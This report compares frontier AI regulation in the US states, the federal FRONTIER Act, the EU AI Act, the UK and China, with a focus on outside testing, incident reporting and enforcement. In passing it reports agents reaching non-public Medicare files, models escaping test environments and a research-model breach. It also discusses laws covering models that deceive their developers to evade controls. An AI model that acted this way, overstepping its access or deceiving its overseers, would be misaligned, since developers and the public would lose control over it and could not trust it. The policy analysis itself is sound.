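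The White House can also object to a release. In spring 2026 it opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the administration's authority to object. A company cannot know beforehand what the consequences of refusing to comply will be.

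### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law on frontier models now in force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later modifications. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

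A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain specified ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, though a company could apparently meet this requirement by disclosing that it makes little use of them.

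The law also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. Because the developer can publish the report and release the model simultaneously, the law does not guarantee outsiders time to examine the evidence before release. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. This requirement comes closest to addressing the risks exposed by the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

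Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The OpenAI agent that reached non-public Medicare files in Australia injured nobody, so the law probably would not have required a report unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way. The Hugging Face breach might qualify under the deception clause, but lawyers could dispute that.

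The state attorney general enforces these rules and can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer, and far less for the leading companies, although fines for several violations could add up. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This may matter more than the fines, because staff can see internal records that the attorney general would not know to ask for.

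Two other California proposals concern those who check AI developers and their systems. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The penalty under the bill would be the loss of that defence. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. It would not itself require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

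### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws focus on published safety frameworks and on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

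Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which the other two laws do not. An auditor could uncover a broken promise that, under California's law, might stay hidden until an employee reported it or the attorney general investigated. But the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework, and because audits are annual, a developer could release a model soon after one audit and replace it before the next.

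### Release without an outside test

None of these three laws requires a model to pass an outside test before release. California requires publication by the time of release, New York takes the same approach, and Illinois adds a yearly check on compliance. A developer that followed its framework, reported its incidents and passed its audit could release a model even if independent experts thought its safeguards inadequate. A state could sue over false statements or broken commitments, and ordinary liability law would apply to any harm, but these remedies usually come after release.

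State legislators have tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators dropped the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Under both bills, the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. Neither bill would have required a certificate from an outside tester.

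### The federal campaign against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, namely the money left in a grant programme after networks are built. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers later stages of the campaign against state AI laws.

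In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they clash with federal regulation. This means the state laws would give way even though Congress never expressly displaced them. In the autumn the Justice Department created a broader Super Intelligence Task Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will absorb the earlier task force's work and also cover criminal cases and guidance for prosecutors.

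Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems rather than catastrophic risk. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but businesses had opposed the act from the beginning and Colorado had already delayed it once.

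In Utah, the administration intervened against a bill that was still in the legislature. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the 10^26 threshold and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan. On 12 February, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

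The letter worked without legal force because Republicans control Utah's legislature and a Republican president had asked them to stop. It had less effect on voters, who in June chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back and that Utah lawmakers are now considering whether to make audits mandatory as well.

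### Whether an executive order can displace a state statute

Alan Butler, EPIC's president, responded to Order 14365 within days, writing that the US president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. His claim has a strong legal basis. The Constitution places federal law above state law, but a president's instruction to officials is not enough to displace a state statute. The statute must conflict with the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a rule that an agency made under powers Congress gave it. Under Order 14365, government lawyers can challenge state laws in court, but judges decide whether those laws stand.

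EPIC says the FTC also lacks the authority to preempt state law. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. A policy statement is weaker than a regulation because it announces how an agency reads the law and does not bind anyone outside the agency.

The administration's preference for voluntary testing also weakens its argument that federal policy implicitly preempts state law. A company can both give the NSA 30 days of access to a model and publish the framework that California requires, so the two do not conflict. Courts have sometimes found that a federal decision not to regulate also bars states from regulating, but such a decision must also rest on authority from Congress.

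Opponents of state laws have better arguments that do not depend on the executive order. They can argue that one large state's rules burden commerce across the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Opponents can also argue that disclosure laws force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. An AI developer could make a similar claim against SB 53, and the state would reply that it is asking for facts about the safety of a product, which governments have more freedom to demand.

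There is also a policy case for uniform rules, whatever the courts decide. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel Keith covered that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent duties burden smaller businesses most. For frontier models, the burden looks modest so far because California and New York have similar requirements, aimed mainly at companies with revenue above $500 million. Butler accepted the value of a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Only Congress can set uniform rules by statute, and neither Butler nor Fiefia expected it to pass a comprehensive law within the next year.

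## Existing rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union has a binding safety law for frontier models and a regulator that can demand access to them. The United Kingdom has experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to give them access to models. China requires many public AI services to undergo an official check before launch, but the check mostly concerns the content the services produce, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

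### One model under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. Much of it governs particular uses of AI, such as recruitment software, but one chapter covers "general-purpose AI models". That chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

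Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Only developers of models "with systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, also have safety duties.

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so an American company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sold it in Europe would face safety duties there but not in California. A developer with 100,000 leading chips would reach Europe's threshold in about three days and California's in 29. The European Commission can amend the threshold as technology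 changes. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. If the Commission learns of a model that the company didn't report, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. The company can continue training without waiting for a reply, since the notice is not an application for a licence.

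### Who tests the model

The company must do the testing. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced unofficially on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to use are not exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

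Article 55 does not require an outside tester. The Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", particularly before a model first goes on the market.

The requirement for outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as operational guidance on complying with the Act. A company that signs can use the Code's Safety and Security chapter to show that it meets Article 55, while a company that doesn't must satisfy the Commission another way.

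The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which publicly refused to sign in 2025, is not on the list, and neither are the large Chinese developers. These companies still have to obey the Act, but they have not committed to the Code's methods.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it started looking early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it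 decides whether the risks are acceptable.

While the Code was being drafted, interface, a Berlin think tank, argued that outside assessment should be the default, and that developers should be excused only if they searched for an assessor for four weeks and found none. The final version has almost the same excuse but adds the exception for similar models. A developer would struggle to use that exception for its most capable model yet, because greater capability usually brings new risks. The exception seems reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but the developer makes the comparison first, and the AI Office may review it only later.

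The signatory also chooses its evaluators, so the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe in private auditing remains. By the time it releases the model, the signatory must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. If it sends an interim report on time, it can take another 15 working days to send the full one. The AI Office has no fixed period to review the report before release, and the signatory does not need its approval.

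The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California generally allows 15 days.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The first of those powers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, is to demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how developers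 trained them.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself when the documents contain too little information to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Before testing, the office must consult a board of member state representatives. It can then use its own staff or appoint outside experts.

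The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal which tests the examiners are running. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. The Commission would also decide what to examine, whereas OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

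When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or management with AI companies, and any contracts the expert has had with them over at least the previous 12 months. It may still appoint an expert who has had such a contract, which widens the pool of experts but risks conflicts of interest.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a developer that fails to comply can be fined.

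In an emergency, the Commission may not have to wait for an evaluation. The July regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach of the Act. A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that the Act only authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures, not to give itself a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already covers restrictions and that the regulation just lets it act sooner. No court has yet ruled on the question.

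Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for each violation. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to take a measure the Commission requested, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

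The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to cancel or reduce a fine. The Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine, so signing has some value even for a developer that later breaks the rules.

These powers allow the Commission to make something close to an adequacy assessment. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the Commission can therefore find fault with a company that fully followed its own safety framework.

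### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

In late August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

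In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The Commission already had the legal power to evaluate models, but it was still building its own secure environments for testing them. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had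 been and which had happened in Europe. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models. That goes further than the wording of Article 55. Signatories of the Code have promised outside testing, subject to the two exceptions, but a non-signatory such as Meta could argue that strong internal testing is enough. The Commission could reply that "state of the art" evaluation now includes testing by outsiders. If it wins, outside testing will become compulsory in practice without any change to the Act.

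Whether the Act covers research models is a harder question. Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The Commission could respond that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. That argument is stronger for a model that is on sale or being prepared for sale in Europe than for one that stays in the laboratory.

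As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, evaluated or restricted a model, or fined anyone under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Virkkunen said information requests always come first and investigations could follow. The Commission has also shown that it will fine American technology companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets.

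The Act's latest prohibition, in force since 2 December, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is more than twice that for failing to manage a systemic risk.

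### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

No British statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic capabilities or to let anyone else do so. UK AISI examines many leading models before release, but only because their developers have agreed. If it finds a problem, it can tell the developer and advise ministers, but it cannot delay the release or impose a fine.

In August 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He also said the government might legislate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported.

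Weeks later, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access.

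Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law might not have solved the problem, because an American developer under pressure from its own government could have kept the model out of Britain. But the law would have given the developer a legal reason to resist that pressure, and given ministers a rule to enforce if the company sold the model in Britain anyway.

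The Labour Party promised such a law before it took office in 2024. In a document on AI cyber security, the UK government repeated the pledge to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that ministers had not published a consultation. A year later, after a change of prime minister, there was still no bill.

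On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the committee cited the "scale and seriousness" of the threats that AI poses to human rights. Its concern is broader than frontier testing. Separate regulators for data protection, competition and communications apply their own laws to AI, and none is responsible for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The government doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

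The October announcement was more limited. Ministers said they would look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her warning that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident. The Anthropic cases showed that victims may not notice an incident.

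Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a much more drastic bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban artificial superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources that developers could use to build it. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but it lacks government support, without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

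### China: assessment and filing before launch

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers a service to the public. The central rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued with six other agencies in 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots.

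The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone else, then submits the results and supporting documents to the CAC's local office. Local officials examine the application and pass it to the national regulator. In practice, filing works more like a licence than a formality, because a company cannot safely launch its chatbot until the regulator has accepted the application. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had accepted 346 services. Officials also question models directly. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they had put batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba.

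A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks that the assessment covers, among them incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

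These tests measure the content an ordinary user would see with all the filters in place. A test for catastrophic capabilities measures what the model could do for a determined attacker, or on its own initiative. A model that knew how to make a pathogen more contagious could pass a content test if it refused to discuss the subject, but anyone who found a way around the refusal or obtained the weights could still get that knowledge. A harmless model could fail for giving the wrong answer about Chinese history.

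If a service breaks the rules, regulators can warn the company, order it to correct the fault or suspend the service, and impose penalties under other laws on cybersecurity and data. The 2023 measures do not apply to research or to products not offered to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not cover a Chinese counterpart of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

Two sets of rules from 2026 extend China's system. In April the CAC and four other departments issued regulations on "anthropomorphic" services, which imitate human personality and conversation. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* explains that the regulations require security assessments and algorithm filings according to risk, and propose a platform where companies could test services under supervision. The regulations took effect on 15 July. The South China Morning Post reported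 that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the date approached, so the rules affected products before regulators had to enforce them.

The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the guidelines on AI agents on 8 May. The guidelines promote agents as much as they restrain them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines identify 19 uses to encourage, in fields from scientific research to public services. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

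City News Service calls the document a set of rules, but Xinhua, the state news agency, calls it implementation guidelines. Its effect will depend largely on the standards that agencies write under it. The tiers depend on the sector in which someone uses an agent, not on how capable its model is, so an agent that books hospital appointments could face stricter checks than a far more capable one that writes software.

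Authority is split among these agencies. The CAC leads on filing and content, which its officials know best. MIIT deals with the industry and, with other authorities, has issued guidelines on ethics reviews that require models to be robust and controllable. The planning agency wants companies to adopt AI quickly. No single body is responsible for testing frontier models for catastrophic capabilities before release.

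The Chinese government does recognise those dangers. In September 2026 it issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the risks of agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Earlier versions discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But those versions were guidance, and a company could file a chatbot without passing a test for either danger.

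### Which system comes nearest

The EU comes closest to compulsory independent testing for catastrophic risks. It is the only one of the three that legally requires developers to look for such risks and gives the Commission the right to examine a model when their answers are unsatisfactory. But a developer can release a model before any outsider has tested it, either by using an exception in the Code or by declining to sign the Code and justifying its own methods instead. The Commission decides when to use its right of access and has not yet publicly done so.

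China has stronger control over timing because officials can hold back a public service until they are satisfied. If they tested at that stage for help with weapons or for loss of control, China would have a form of compulsory pre-release review. The review would still not be independent of the government, because the CAC answers to the Communist Party's leadership and enforces its political line.

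British testers already do much of what supporters of compulsory testing want. They look for dangerous capabilities before release, and developers do not pay them. They lack only the legal right to insist on testing, and the events of September showed how quickly access can become uncertain without that right.

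## Assessment by licensed private bodies

The FRONTIER Act would give private assessors a legal right of access to frontier developers, which British government testers lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the version dated 22 July to committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, most importantly in how it treats state laws.

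### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covered workforce training and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their own safety plans. The draft would also have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI models, but let states regulate how people use them. The freeze and the auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

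According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. The three-year freeze was in the June draft, but some press reports attribute it to the July bill. Keith, for instance, describes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticising a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act". The July text restricts the states on fewer subjects than the draft did, but its restrictions have no expiry date.

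### Three tiers of developer

The US House of Representatives text sorts developers first by training compute and then by money. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
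| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor |

A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor, however capable its model was. A laboratory with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending would need an auditor but not an assessor.

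The tests also count a developer's affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might treat this as a drafting error, but until then such a parent could dispute which tier its laboratory was in.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California's law uses the same thresholds. The model must cause the harm by giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or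 do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These limits exclude some large harms. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed several hundred people, the deaths would not count, because bad advice is not on the list. If criminals used a model to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, a developer could argue that the $2 billion loss came from 20,000 separate incidents. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage.

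The federal bill's duty to report incidents is wider than California's because it does not require a death or injury. A developer would have 72 hours to report "loss of control" of a frontier model or theft of its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the bill, although the bill does not define loss of control and OpenAI could have disputed whether the phrase covered the breach.

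### The yearly audit and the six-monthly assessment

The compliance auditor must describe any material departures from the developer's framework and examine the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor has a right of access to records, systems and staff, but the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and forbid note-taking and copying.

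A licensed assessor would have a stronger position. The developer's security rules for assessors must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the assessor must disclose in its report any material limit on what it could see. The assessor's work also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

The assessor sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this response is adequate. By the thirtieth day, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment.

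The assessor can report more often than every six months. If it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

A developer that refuses access, misses a report or fails to hire an assessor faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year of refusal could cost up to $365 million. But failing to make the corrections an assessor recommends is not on the list of punishable violations, so a developer could answer a critical report on time, change very little and still avoid these fines. The Under Secretary has to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules might close this gap, but a developer could challenge them in court as going beyond what Congress had authorised.

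### Getting, keeping and losing a licence

An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable protection in the models it assesses. An assessor can only recommend changes, so it cannot guarantee that protection, and the Under Secretary would have to interpret "to ensure" loosely to license anyone.

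The bill does not specify who pays the assessor, but presumably the developer would, since it has to "retain" one. The bill bans fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit but has no such ban for assessors. Instead, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make assessors disclose their sources of funding. With so few companies in the top tier, an assessor with three clients might get a third of its income from each and still meet the legal test of independence from the industry.

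The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the assessor departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An assessor also loses its licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to be strict despite their incentive to please clients. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing many minor warnings, which might make a serious one hard to spot. The bill bans knowing misrepresentation by assessors but sets no fine for it, so loss of the licence is the main sanction.

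Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomes the plan to license competing assessors. Congress would set one standard, and the assessors would improve their methods as the science developed. But competition could also weaken assessments if developers hired the least demanding assessor. The threat of revocation is meant to prevent this, but it works only if officials notice poor assessments before something goes wrong.

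A licensed assessor would be immune under federal and state law from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack therefore could not sue the assessor, even if the assessor had lied. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. That definition requires the wrongdoer to have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, and it would not cover an assessor that followed the rules.

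Without some protection from liability, few firms might apply for licences, because a small assessment firm could not pay for a disaster of that size and insurers might refuse to cover it. But this argument supports a cap on damages or a public insurance fund just as well as it supports near-total immunity. Victims could still sue the developer, which gets no such protection.

### When benefits outweigh risks

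To apply the bill's test that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, the assessor has to estimate the probability and size of each. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, and at that rate the epidemic would cost $1.3 trillion. The model passes if the epidemic's probability is one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1.3 billion, but fails if it is one in 20, which makes the expected loss $65 billion.

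The two sides balance at a probability of about one in 65. Nobody can yet measure the probability of such an event precisely enough to say whether a model is above or below that. The $20 billion is not much easier to forecast, and people who test whether models can help with biological weapons have no particular skill at forecasting it.

The bill also does not specify what the assessor should compare the model with. If last year's model already provides most of the same benefits at lower risk, the new model adds much less than $20 billion.

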